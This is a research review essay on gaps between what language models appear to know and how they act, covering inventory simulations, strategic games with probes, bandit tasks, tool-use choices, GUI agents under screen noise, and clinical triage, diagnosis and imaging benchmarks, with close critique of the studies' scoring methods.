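Claude Sonnet 5 clearly under-reacted in the simulation where it scored 0.26. The port was congested from week 17 to week 24, and demand rose in week 20. Claude noticed the trouble building in week 16 and skipped that week's sea order, planning to reassess once conditions eased. By week 22 it had no stock left. It still counted 104 units in transit as four to five weeks' supply, although they were held up by the congestion it had diagnosed, and wrote that "ordering more now would only add to an already oversized pipeline". It ended four consecutive weeks with no stock, and each of those weeks cost between $660 and $823. The Bayesian policy kept placing modest orders, which arrived after the port cleared.

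A sea order takes at least three weeks, so an order in week 22 could not have filled the shelves before week 25. The shortage probably began with the orders that Claude skipped or kept too small several weeks earlier. This delay makes it hard to judge an agent's decisions one week at a time.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a canal closure that lasted only two weeks. It correctly identified the closure in the first week, then fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in extra units and ordered another 80. At the time, it was selling about 20 units a week and already had 117 in transit. It correctly noted when the canal reopened, but by then it had committed the money. Its skill in that simulation was −1.45.

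A single model can make both mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 had negative skill in nine simulations, and in each it spent more on air freight than its entire extra cost over the simple policy. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption, so Claude was mostly paying too much to deal with real problems. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. In 87% of the simulations with a price spike, it never fixed its freight rate, even though it mentioned the spikes in its notes.

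Counting stockouts would detect only under-reaction. Grok 4.5 ran out of stock in 24% of the disrupted weeks it had diagnosed correctly, compared with 34% for Claude Sonnet 5, which had far better skill. All four models had their highest rates in simulations with long disruptions, at 34% to 43%. Some of those shortages reflect how severe the disruptions were.

### A correct name can hide a poor belief

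Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at choosing actions, not at working out the hidden state. But a model gets credit for a diagnosis just by naming the right factor as a current problem, and false alarms don't lower its detection score, so a model that named all six factors every week would get a perfect score.

The score also doesn't measure how confident the model is or how long it expects the disruption to last. In the first week of the canal closure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote that the disruption was "confirmed", although a false alarm would have produced the same ship counts. Given how often the simulation produces closures and false alarms, the chance of a real closure was about 71%. DeepSeek's diagnosis was correct but overconfident, and the best action depends on confidence, as in the tiger problem.

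Deb and Krishnan acknowledge that the Bayesian policy has another advantage, because it is given the true probability that each kind of disruption will start, continue or end. The models get only a description in words, so some of the difference in skill may come from worse forecasts. The policy's advantage can't explain why GPT-5.4 did so much better than Grok 4.5 with the same description, or why Grok usually lost to a policy that doesn't use symptoms. Something went wrong after these models had identified the problem, but the error could have been in the forecast or in the choice of order.

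One way to separate the two would be to ask for the model's probabilities and calculate the best action for someone who held them.

### Reading beliefs from inside the model

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, did this calculation in simple games with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B in each of several rounds. The model sees the payoffs and every past move, but not the fixed probability with which the opponent chooses A.

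The researchers trained linear probes to read that probability from the model's internal activity just before it chose, and also asked the model for its estimate in words. They did the same for other hidden facts, such as an opponent's card in a version of poker. The probes were more accurate than the model's own words for four of the five facts. The exception was the secret word in a party game, for which the researchers had to use a cruder way of reading the activity.

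This invented example shows how the test of actions works. Suppose the probe gives a 70% chance that the opponent will play A. Playing A would earn the model 2 points if the opponent plays A and 9 if the opponent plays B. Playing B would earn it 6 or 5 points, respectively. On average, A is worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1 points and B is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.7, so a player with this belief should always play B.

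Choosing in this way would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95% of games. That figure doesn't show how much they lost, because it includes games where the gain would be small. In the example, a model that already plays B 90% of the time would gain only 0.16 points by always playing it. But the actual losses were large. Llama 3.1 70B got only 34.4% of the way from random choice to the best possible play, and acting on its decoded beliefs would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

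The models may not have worked out these beliefs themselves, because a probe is trained on the right answers and could learn to compute them. Sobotka and colleagues checked this by training an equally simple predictor on the public record of the game. It did much worse than the probe on most of the hidden facts, but nearly as well on the opponent's strategy, the belief used in the payoff test, because estimating that strategy mostly requires counting past moves. The probe may therefore have done some of the counting. The estimates the models gave in words are better evidence because they involve no probe, and acting on them would also have raised payoffs.

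Part of the problem was the letter labeling each option. The models often gave the best action a probability above 90% when it was labeled A, but a lower and widely varying probability when it was labeled B. Swapping the labels showed that the preference followed the letter, not the order of the options.

The researchers also altered the models' internal activity to make it represent a different belief about the opponent. In the two-action games, this moved the models' choices towards those that suited the new belief in only about 70% of trials (chance would be 50%). Writing the decoded belief into the prompt affected the choices much more but did not consistently raise payoffs, so the models' difficulty went beyond putting their beliefs into words.

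Newer models may do better. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between beliefs and actions largely closed in games with two actions, but it reopened when the researchers added a third.

### When the beliefs fail too

Sobotka and colleagues also found that the models' beliefs were brittle, so the step between belief and action can't explain all of their poor play. In one experiment, the model had to work out which of two types its opponent was. When the prompt gave each type's strategy, the probes identified the right type more than 75% of the time for the larger models. When each type had one strategy for "blue" rounds and another for "red" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. In the hardest version, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model had to derive the strategies before comparing them with the moves. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell further, sometimes almost to chance.

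The models' beliefs also got worse as games went on. Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in a model's belief with the change given by Bayes' rule. The correlation between the two fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the two-action games and by the third turn in the other games. The later changes were also too small, so the models gave new evidence too little weight. The first and last moves were easiest to read from the models' internal activity, and the middle ones were hardest.

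The larger models chose the right response to the opponent's type most often in the hardest version of the game, where their beliefs about that type were least accurate. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have acted directly on the past moves and the payoffs, without working out the type. An inaccurate belief does little harm if the decision doesn't use it, as in the navigation test by Hu and colleagues.

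These experiments vary how hard the inference is and how long the game lasts. They don't vary how reliable the evidence is.

### Computing the right choice and making another

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that had written out the correct calculation immediately before acting. The tests were bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payouts, in this case coloured buttons.

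A standard method for such problems, called UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest. In its usual form, the score is

average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of presses so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. Suppose that after 20 presses, the red button has paid 0.5 on average over 18 tries and the blue one 0.3 over two tries. Red scores 0.5 + 0.58 = 1.08 and blue scores 0.3 + 1.73 = 2.03, so the player should press blue, since two tries say little about how good it is. A button that nobody has tried comes before both.

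The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B to write down this method, calculate the scores and act on them. The model identified the right button in its reasoning 87% of the time. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction) it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

This failure seems to come mainly from too little exploration. Making the agents try every button once at the start helped more than any other method tested, and the 27B model then almost matched UCB. That model could choose well once it had some information about every option, but it seldom risked a low payout to get that information.

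Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train smaller versions of the model, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The models wrote out their reasoning and chose a button, and training strengthened the reasoning and choices that led to high payouts. After training, both models' payouts were closer to what they would have earned by always pressing the best button, and the 2B model tried more of the buttons. With an added bonus for pressing a new button, the share of buttons tried rose from 50% to 70%. The 87% and 21% figures are for the 27B model, which the researchers did not train, so the smaller models' better scores don't directly show that more of their actions followed from correct reasoning.

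The researchers compared overall scores at three levels of payout noise. But the figures for reasoning and action come from one set of 64 games, so they don't show which of the two worsens more as payouts become noisier.

### Deciding when to use a tool

An agent often has to decide whether to answer from memory or use a tool, such as a calculator or a search engine. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied this decision in four small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model every question ten times without tools. If the model got a question wrong at least once, they counted the tool as necessary for that model on that question. They then made the tool available and recorded whether the model used it.

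The models' decisions about whether to use a tool didn't match their need for one in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B used a calculator it didn't need in 38.2% of cases and failed to use one it needed in 3.5%. Llama-3.2-3B more often failed to use a calculator it needed (39.0%) than used one it didn't need (15.0%).

Cheng and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict from each model's internal activity whether the model needed the tool. In the two models whose errors they traced, the probe was right in most of the cases where the model's action was wrong, and these errors occurred even when the probe was very confident. The researchers then used the probe's predictions to force or block tool use on new questions. The table compares the mismatches before and after this change with those from never using the tool, calculated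 from the published counts for all questions.

| Model and questions | Model decides | Never uses the tool | Probe decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 42% | 14% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 38% | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 29% | 28% | 16% |

The probe did best every time, so the models' activity contained useful information that their choices did not reflect. It is less clear whether the models "knew" they needed help, because long sums are visibly harder than short ones and a probe trained on the right answers could be picking up the length of the sum. The probes worked less well on factual questions, which usually give fewer clues about how hard they are.

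The comparison also gives the same weight to both kinds of error. By this measure, Qwen3-8B would have done much better on arithmetic if it had never used the calculator. But getting a hard sum wrong may do far more harm than checking an easy one unnecessarily. Using the calculator more often than necessary can therefore be sensible, just as it can be sensible to brake early when the distance to a pedestrian is uncertain.

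### Does thinking first close the gap?

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested 18 larger models on 1,076 tasks. Some tasks need tools throughout, some need none, and the rest are a mixture. In one test, the model sees the task and a list of tools and says which are essential, without doing the task. In the other, it simply does the task with the tools available. The researchers compare the results task by task:

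gap = share judged correctly but done wrongly − share judged wrongly but done correctly

"Done" here means only using the right tools. On tasks that need tools throughout, the standard version of Qwen3-235B had a gap of 42.58 points (43.87 − 1.29), compared with 1.96 points (4.31 − 2.35) for a version that writes out its reasoning first.

The results are different on tasks that need no tools, so the evidence that thinking turns knowledge into action is weaker than it looks. The scores in the table include partial credit for choosing some of the right tools.

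| Tasks | Version | Judgement of tools | Use of tools | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools needed throughout | Standard | 98.7% | 57.3% | 42.58 |
| Tools needed throughout | Thinking | 97.7% | 97.2% | 1.96 |
| No tools needed | Standard | 8.0% | 45.5% | −37.18 |
| No tools needed | Thinking | 24.6% | 18.9% | 6.28 |

The thinking version used tools more readily, whether or not it needed them. This helped on tasks where every part required a tool and hurt on tasks where no part did. Its judgement barely changed on the first group, so most of the improvement there could come from a general tendency to use tools. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons before it acts, had a gap of 44.51 points on the same tasks.

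An agent can also have a small gap and make many errors, because the gap is one kind of mismatch minus the other and leaves out the tasks where both the judgement and the action were wrong. On the mixed tasks, GPT-4o had a gap of zero but got both wrong 89.4% of the time.

Even models with good judgement often used tools unnecessarily. GPT-5 correctly judged 94.2% of the no-tool tasks but did only 58.5% of them without tools. Part of this gap may come from the instructions. In the judgement test, models were asked which tools were essential, but in the other test they weren't told to avoid inessential ones. A model can therefore correctly judge that it doesn't need a translation tool and still use one without contradicting itself.

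### Screens with pop-ups, delays and misleading buttons

In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents that operate websites and phone apps. The agents attempted 207 tasks with clean screens and with 42 kinds of disturbance, such as pop-ups, slow loading, fake search bars and incoming calls. People who tried a sample of the disturbed tasks completed them all within the ten steps the agents were allowed, so the disturbances had not removed the information or controls needed for those tasks.

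Each agent had three attempts at each task, and the researchers counted a task as completed if any attempt succeeded. Every agent completed fewer tasks with the disturbances, losing between 13.8% and 78.6% of its clean score. The best one, Self-Operating Computer, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%. There were only 35 phone tasks. Two phone agents each completed 14 of them (40.0%) with clean screens, but with the disturbances one completed nine (25.7%) and the other, AppAgent, completed three (8.6%).

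Allowing three attempts makes the agents look more reliable than they are. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, Self-Operating Computer's scores would imply single-attempt success rates of about 48% with clean screens and 34% with disturbed ones. That would be a relative loss of 28%, compared with 17% in the published scores.

The disturbances also changed how the agents worked. Wu and colleagues counted the steps they would have to add, remove or replace to turn an agent's disturbed run into its clean one, then divided that count by the length of the clean run. Self-Operating Computer had the highest result, 1.34, and completed the most tasks under disturbance, while AppAgent had the lowest, 0.79, and completed the fewest. An agent that detours around a pop-up adds steps but may still reach its goal, whereas one that gives up early adds few. The average was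 0.81 even when both the clean and disturbed runs succeeded, although an agent's runs often differ without any disturbance.

The kind of disturbance mattered more than how bad the screen looked. Timing disturbances, such as delays and interruptions, cut completed tasks by 35.3%, misleading or contradictory content cut them by 26.7%, and changes to the screen's appearance cut them by 16.0%. Blurring the screen and removing its colour had almost no effect, but incoming calls made the agents fail every task they had completed in its clean version. A call can take over the screen between steps, so an action chosen for the old screen may no longer make sense.

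Safety also declined. Claude's computer-use agent avoided unsafe actions in 98.6% of clean runs and 78.6% of disturbed ones. AppAgent's rate fell from 100% to 54.3%.

None of these measures shows whether the agents understood the screen. An agent that clicks a fake search bar may have mistaken it for the real one, or recognised it and clicked the wrong place. Among related benchmarks, *D-GARA* (2025) puts phone agents through five kinds of everyday anomaly, and *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) adds noise from users and tools for agents that call tools or search for information. As Wu and colleagues describe them, the first measures whether agents complete their tasks and the second also examines the steps they take, so neither would separate a misunderstanding from a bad choice.

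### Judgement and action with distracting tools

Li and colleagues scored judgement and action separately, with and without noise. The noise was ten tools the task did not need, chosen where possible from the same service as the useful ones so that they seemed relevant. These distractors hide no information, and an ideal agent would ignore them.

On tasks that need tools throughout, the share with both judgement and action right fell. In some of the tasks that were no longer fully correct, only the action was wrong, and in the rest both were wrong. If ten tasks in every hundred stopped being fully correct and split evenly between these two groups, correct actions would fall by ten and correct judgements by five. We would expect this pattern if noise harms decisions more than beliefs.

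On the mixed tasks, the share with a correct judgement and a wrong action fell instead, by 16 to 18 points, and most of those tasks moved into the group where both were wrong. The distractors had therefore damaged the models' judgement on tasks where their actions were already wrong. Actions had little room to get worse, since even without distractors GPT-5 used the right tools on only 9% of the mixed tasks. On tasks that need no tools, the distractors mainly harmed judgement in GPT models and action in Gemini models.

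Adding tools may also make the judgement test harder for reasons that have little to do with understanding the task. The model has to mark every tool on the list as essential or not, so ten more tools give it ten more chances to make a mistake. Li and colleagues compared only the original list with the longer one, so we can't tell from their results whether judgement or action would fail first if the number of distractors rose gradually.

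## Do clinical models change their advice more readily than their findings?

Doctors often have to diagnose patients and decide what to do from incomplete or confusing information. Patients and clinicians now ask language models for help with both. Small changes in the wording of a patient's message can change a model's advice, sometimes when doctors' advice stays the same. It is much less clear that the advice changes more readily than the diagnosis, because the main tests of advice don't include a diagnosis, and in other tests, diagnoses also change easily.

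### Findings, diagnoses and advice

Suppose a model receives a chest X-ray with a small shadow in the right lung. It could describe the image ("a chest X-ray with a shadow in the right lung"), draw a box around the shadow, give a diagnosis ("probably an old infection"), or advise on care ("have a CT scan within two weeks"). Only the advice is a decision. The other three outputs are descriptions, though the diagnosis is also a belief because nobody can see the infection itself.

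Advice depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do, as well as on how likely each illness is. Suppose that sending a seriously ill patient home does 19 times as much harm as an unnecessary hospital visit. If p is the probability that the patient is seriously ill, going to hospital is the better advice when

p × 19 > (1 − p) × 1

which is true whenever p is above 5%. If a reworded message moves a model's estimate from 4% to 6%, the advice should change, although "probably nothing serious" is still the right description. If the estimate moves from 30% to 60%, the most likely diagnosis changes but the advice should not. The second case is the kind that Henrion and colleagues had in mind when they argued that errors harm decisions less than diagnoses.

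A new wording could also change how a model weighs the two harms without changing its estimate of p, so a change in advice doesn't show that the estimate changed.

### Rewording the patient's message

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, altered 200 descriptions of patients in ways meant to preserve the medical facts. In half of them, which came from cancer patients' questions and Reddit posts, a language model swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added hedges such as "kind of" and "maybe", or added expressive words such as "wow" and "really". The other half came mostly from medical exams. For these, an AI agent playing a doctor questioned another playing the patient, and a model then summarised the patient's answers.

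Four language models and 36 medical students answered three yes-or-no questions about each version: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should come in to see someone, and whether they needed a test, scan, referral or other medical resource. The students recommended self-care far more often than the models did.

The researchers conclude that changes of gender and style affected the models more than the students. They measured this with mutual information, which shows how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the altered text:

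MI = Σ P(a, b) × log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

In this formula, a and b are the answers to the two versions, and the sum covers all four combinations of yes and no. The score is meant to measure how stable the advice is, but it is also low when nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose a model recommends self-care in 2 of 100 cases and gives the same answers after the rewording. With base-2 logarithms, it scores 0.14. A student who recommends self-care in 40 of 100 cases, then changes five answers from yes to no and five from no to yes, scores 0.51. The real models almost never recommended self-care and almost always recommended tests or other resources, so their low scores may partly reflect uniform rather than unstable advice.

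The conversations and summaries, by contrast, changed the students' advice much more than the models'. With summaries, the students recommended self-care over 30% more often and tests or other resources 20% less often. They may have been responding reasonably to missing information, since the AI patient revealed only what the AI doctor asked about. Different students also read the original and altered versions of each case, so some of the apparent changes were disagreements between people.

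### When the physicians' advice stays the same

A larger test used practising physicians and measured accuracy instead of mutual information. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five models and ten physicians the same three questions. The physicians had 12 years' experience on average. The researchers used GPT-4o to change the patient's gender or tone, and the correct answer was the one most of three physicians gave for the original text.

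Rewording a case might accidentally alter something medically important. To reduce this risk, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same for both versions. The table shows each group's accuracy on the original text and the change in accuracy on these stable cases, in percentage points. The overall change also includes the self-care question.

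| | Accuracy on original text | Change: visit | Change: tests and referrals | Change: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.5 | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −6.0 | −2.6 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −2.5 | −3.4 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −16.3 | −15.6 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −12.5 | −19.5 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −0.2 | +0.1 | −1.3 |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 were about as accurate as the physicians on the original text, but Qwen2.5 lost more than three times as much accuracy when the wording changed. MedGemma barely changed, but its advice was already poor on the original text. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have scored about 84% or 85%.

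The physicians' 0.8-point change is weak evidence of how stable their answers are, because the researchers selected cases for that stability. They included a case only if at least two of the three physicians agreed with the correct answer both before and after the rewording, so the physicians' average accuracy could hardly change.

The Reddit questions give a fairer comparison, since the published scores cover nearly all of them and don't depend on the physicians' answers staying the same. Making the language more colourful lowered the physicians' average accuracy from 88.1% to 83.1% and GPT-4o's from 89.9% to 79.8%. Qwen2.5 lost 14 points, but Llama and MedGemma lost about five, the same as the physicians. The physicians' loss is probably exaggerated, because each physician's own vote helped decide which answer to the original text was correct. Some models therefore seem more sensitive to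 wording than physicians, though the difference varies a lot between models.

DeepSeek's accuracy in judging whether the patient should come in fell from 82.8% to between 59% and 62% after each of the four changes to the messages. Removing "he" and adding "maybe" are very different edits, so much of the loss may come from something the new versions share, such as having been rewritten by GPT-4o, rather than from gender or tone. Researchers could test this by having GPT-4o rewrite the messages without changing either.

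The rewording could lead models to recommend either more care or less. One patient had stomach pain after a spicy lunch, and the physicians saw no need for tests. All five models agreed at first but recommended tests when the patient sounded less sure about the symptoms and the lunch. Another patient had found swallowing difficult and painful for a week. When the message became slightly more hesitant, four of the models stopped recommending a visit and tests, both of which the physicians still thought necessary.

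Neither study collected diagnoses from the models, so we can't tell why their advice changed. The models may have become less certain about the cause of the stomach pain and recommended a test to find out more, much as the agent in the tiger problem listens again. Or they may have changed their advice without changing their view of the illness.

### Naming the illness but misjudging the urgency

ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, gives an explanation along with its advice, so researchers can compare the two. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) asked it to explain each case and then choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. They used 60 case descriptions, each in 16 versions. The versions differed in the patient's race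 and gender, whether the patient had difficulty getting care, and whether the description included an "anchoring" remark, such as someone playing down the symptoms.

One patient had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood. When the description gave only symptoms, the tool advised emergency care every time. When it included test results, the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, instead of going to the emergency department, in 5 of the 16 versions. Four of the five published explanations named the condition. They also called some other results, such as normal potassium, reassuring.

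In an asthma case, the tool advised too little urgency in 28 of 32 responses. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the lead author's institution, the tool identified early warning signs of respiratory failure in one asthma scenario but still advised waiting. In several of the published explanations, however, the tool stated that the patient was not in obvious respiratory failure, because they could still speak in full sentences. It recognised the asthma attack but seems to have misjudged how dangerous it was, in which case its advice followed from a mistaken belief rather than a knowing-doing gap.

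The study's most striking result, that the tool understated the urgency in 52% of emergency responses, comes from only 64 responses about these two illnesses. Of the 33 failures, 28 were in the asthma case. In a separate set of 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, the tool always recommended the emergency department.

The effect of the anchoring remarks on advice can depend on how close a case is to a threshold. In borderline cases, where physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency, the advice shifted in 3.3% of responses without the remark and 13.3% with it. In clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, the remark did not make the tool more likely to advise too little urgency (17.9% without it and 13.4% with it). The two measures differ slightly, but we would expect this pattern if noise mainly affects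 decisions close to a threshold.

Most of the shifts in borderline cases probably did little harm. In the largest group of these cases, the choice was between seeing a doctor within 48 hours and going to the emergency department, and 99.5% of the advice stayed within the acceptable range. Changing the patient's race or gender had no statistically significant effect on the advice.

### Mentioning the right treatment without choosing it

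Models can also fail to commit to the right option when nobody has altered the input. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 2,005 decisions about cancer care, most of them from US treatment guidelines. In 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final answer was not fully correct. The researchers call this the "knowledge-to-action gap".

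A model that lists three treatments, including the correct one, but fails to choose between them may not be able to tell which is correct. The researchers say this often happened when guidelines allowed several treatments, or when the choice depended on combining several test results. The gap is also small compared with the models' other errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did best on the guideline questions, got only 37.2% of them right.

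Declining to choose a treatment can also be the correct decision. Some drugs for advanced bowel cancer work only if the tumour lacks certain mutations. If the patient's notes don't include the genetic test, a model can correctly explain which drug would suit each result and then ask for the test. By the researchers' count, about 84% of the guideline questions require the model to ask for more information before acting. That count includes the questions with several permitted treatments, where the researchers also criticise models for asking for more information instead of choosing a treatment. It is therefore hard to know how many of the cases in the gap were real failures to act.

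The more decisive models gave worse advice. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose an action or redirected the patient in 27% and 33% of cases, while the other seven models did so in 5% to 9%. On the guideline questions, these two models acted without necessary information, or chose a treatment too early, about 21% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also had the smallest knowledge-to-action gap, at 3.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small gap to its tendency to choose some action, often the wrong one.

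They argue that committing to a wrong answer in medicine usually does far more harm than recommending that someone consult another person. Training a model to close the gap by committing more often could therefore make its advice more dangerous.

### Diagnoses change too

Rewording can also change diagnoses. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models reworded medical questions. They first checked with other models and a clinical expert that the meaning was the same. They describe clinical models as highly sensitive to such changes. Medical training made some models more stable and others less stable. The questions and models differ from those in the tests of advice, so we can't compare the sizes of the effects.

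Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, come closer to measuring a belief and a decision in the same case. They gave nine models 1,050 published cases, revealing each case one detail at a time, with about 26 details per case. After each detail, the model could wait or commit to one of ten diagnoses, which it could not change later. The decision is when to commit and which diagnosis to choose.

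The researchers also measured the probability the model gave each diagnosis, using a copy of the conversation so the measurement wouldn't affect the run. Three other AI models marked the point at which the evidence first ruled out every diagnosis but the correct one. In runs where the model was still waiting at that point, the average probability it gave the correct diagnosis was between 70% and 86%, depending on the model.

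Many runs didn't last that long. Qwen3-8B committed too early in 99.1% of cases. Writing out its reasoning first raised Qwen3.8-27B's share of early answers from 36.6% to 94.1% and lowered the accuracy of its answers from 72.9% to 36.8%. Blocking early answers raised accuracy in the affected cases by 30 to 48 points across the nine models.

In another experiment, Feng and colleagues shuffled the details that came before the marked point. In 29.0% to 52.9% of cases, the model then either chose a different diagnosis or answered in only one of the two orders. But a model that answers early has seen different evidence in each order, so it may have good reason to choose differently.

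Runs that reached the marked point in both orders avoid this problem, because the model had seen the same details by then. The researchers compared its probabilities for the ten diagnoses between the two orders, using a measure that is zero when they are identical. The averages were only 0.009 to 0.044, yet the outcomes often differed. This is some of the best evidence that a clinical decision can be more fragile than the belief behind it. It doesn't prove a knowing-doing gap, because a small change in probability could be enough to make a model answer instead of wait.

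Text with no medical value also affected the models' responses. Feng and colleagues added either a repeat of an earlier detail or an irrelevant passage, then compared the model's next response with and without the added text. The responses differed in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. In some of these, the model may have switched between waiting and answering rather than between two diagnoses, so the figures don't show how often the diagnosis changed.

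Misleading evidence also clearly changed the models' beliefs. In 318 cases, the researchers added a detail that pointed either weakly or strongly to a wrong diagnosis. The stronger version raised the probability the models gave to that diagnosis and lowered their final accuracy by up to 26.7 points compared with the weaker one. Some increase in probability is reasonable, since the detail did support the wrong diagnosis, but the effect persisted after the models had received all the original evidence.

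### Captions, locations and damaged scans

For medical images, the largest difference is between describing an image and locating something in it. In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) damaged scans and other medical images with blur, noise, compression and faults specific to each type of equipment, then tested how well VLMs could write captions, answer questions and draw a box around a finding (grounding).

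Damaging the images lowered the captions' BLEU scores by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with a reference caption. Performance fell much more on grounding, where the model marks a location with a box. MedGemma's box overlapped the correct one by at least half in 65.4% of cases on clean images but only 22.3% on damaged ones. The newer MedGemma-1.5 fell from 69.2% to 29.0%.

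The comparison between grounding and captioning isn't fair because the researchers had fine-tuned the models for grounding but not for captioning. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, which may have made the models more fragile. In separate tests on outlining organs and abnormalities, models fine-tuned with LoRA lost almost twice as much accuracy as fully fine-tuned ones. Using general-purpose models without fine-tuning would not have solved the problem, because they scored at most 10% on grounding even with clean images, so their scores had little room to fall. Fine-tuning the models for captioning as well would make the comparison fairer.

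The scoring also favours captions. A caption that names the wrong side of the body can still earn credit for the words it shares with the reference, while a box that misses the finding scores nothing.

Performance on some descriptive tasks was fragile without any fine-tuning. Gemini-2.5-flash answered 67.0% of questions about clean images correctly and lost 36.1 points when the images were damaged. MedGemma lost only 3.1 points. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) also reports severe losses when models classified damaged images, including chest X-rays and retinal scans. A doctor relying on these models could receive a wrong finding before asking about treatment.

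None of these image tests asked for advice on care, so they don't show whether a badly placed box would have changed it.

### Planning an operation from video

In *Beyond Trajectory Similarity*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used surgical video to test recognition and planning in the same ten VLMs, though without added noise. The models saw clips from gastric bypass operations, in which surgeons make a small stomach pouch and connect it to the intestine. The models also received the name of the current phase and a list of completed steps. They had to name the current step, list the steps needed to finish the phase, and plan the next phase.

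The researchers accepted any plan that followed rules written by two experienced surgeons. For example, the team must clamp the intestine before injecting dye to test a new connection for leaks, or the dye will escape further down.

The best model, Lingshu-32B, named the current step correctly in 39.4% of clips. It produced a valid plan for finishing the current phase in 31.1% and for the next phase in 46.5%. Planning the next phase therefore seems easier than recognising the current step, the opposite of what we would expect if decisions were the weaker output. Another large model, Hulu-Med-32B, was similar, at 34.0% for recognition and 45.6% for planning the next phase. But most of the smaller models produced valid plans for the next phase less than 3% of the time.

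However, the scores have different standards, because only one name for the current step was correct while many plans could satisfy the rules. The researchers also didn't check whether the model predicted the right next phase. A model could write a standard plan for some later phase without using the video, much as the driving models could plan without seeing the road.

When the researchers told Lingshu the current step, its score for finishing the current phase rose from 31.1% to 51.1%, so poor recognition was a large part of the problem. When they also gave it a list of the steps in each phase, the score rose another 20 points, to 71.1%, so missing knowledge of the procedure mattered about as much.

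Lingshu's score on the next phase fell slightly, from 46.5% to 40.7%, when it was told the current step, then rose to 70.5% when it also received the list. A clearer view of the operation would probably have improved those plans only a little, because the model's main problem was not knowing which steps came next.

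## How much of the difference comes from how answers are scored?

In the surgical test, many plans could count as correct, but the current step had only one correct name. Scoring rules like these can create, hide or reverse a difference in how fast descriptions and decisions degrade. The scale a tester uses to compare the two drops in score can do the same, even when everyone agrees on the scores.

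### One result on several scales

Suppose noise lowers a model's description accuracy from 90% to 81% and its decision accuracy from 50% to 41%. The table compares the two drops in five ways.

| Measure of the drop | Descriptions | Decisions | Larger for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 9 | 9 | Neither |
| Share of the clean score | 10% | 18% | Decisions |
| Increase in errors | 90% | 18% | Descriptions |
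| Log-odds | 0.75 | 0.36 | Descriptions |
| Points, with decisions corrected for guessing | 9 | 12 | Decisions |

The log-odds of an accuracy p are ln(p / (1 − p)). At 90% accuracy, right answers outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so the log-odds are ln 9, or 2.20. When descriptions fall from 90% to 81%, their log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.45, a loss of 0.75. Decisions also lose nine points, from 50% to 41%, but their log-odds fall by only 0.36, from 0 to −0.36. The losses differ because the log-odds scale stretches near 0% and 100%.

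The last row assumes that each decision question has four options and that the descriptions are free text, which a model can hardly get right by guessing. The usual correction is

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

After correcting for a 25% chance of guessing right, decision accuracy falls from 33.3% to 21.3%, a loss of 12 points. If the descriptions were also four-option questions, they would lose 12 points too, making the drops equal again. The correction assumes that a model picks evenly among the options when it can't determine the answer. That is a poor assumption for a driving model that always answers "going ahead", or for the game-playing models that favoured whichever option was labelled A.

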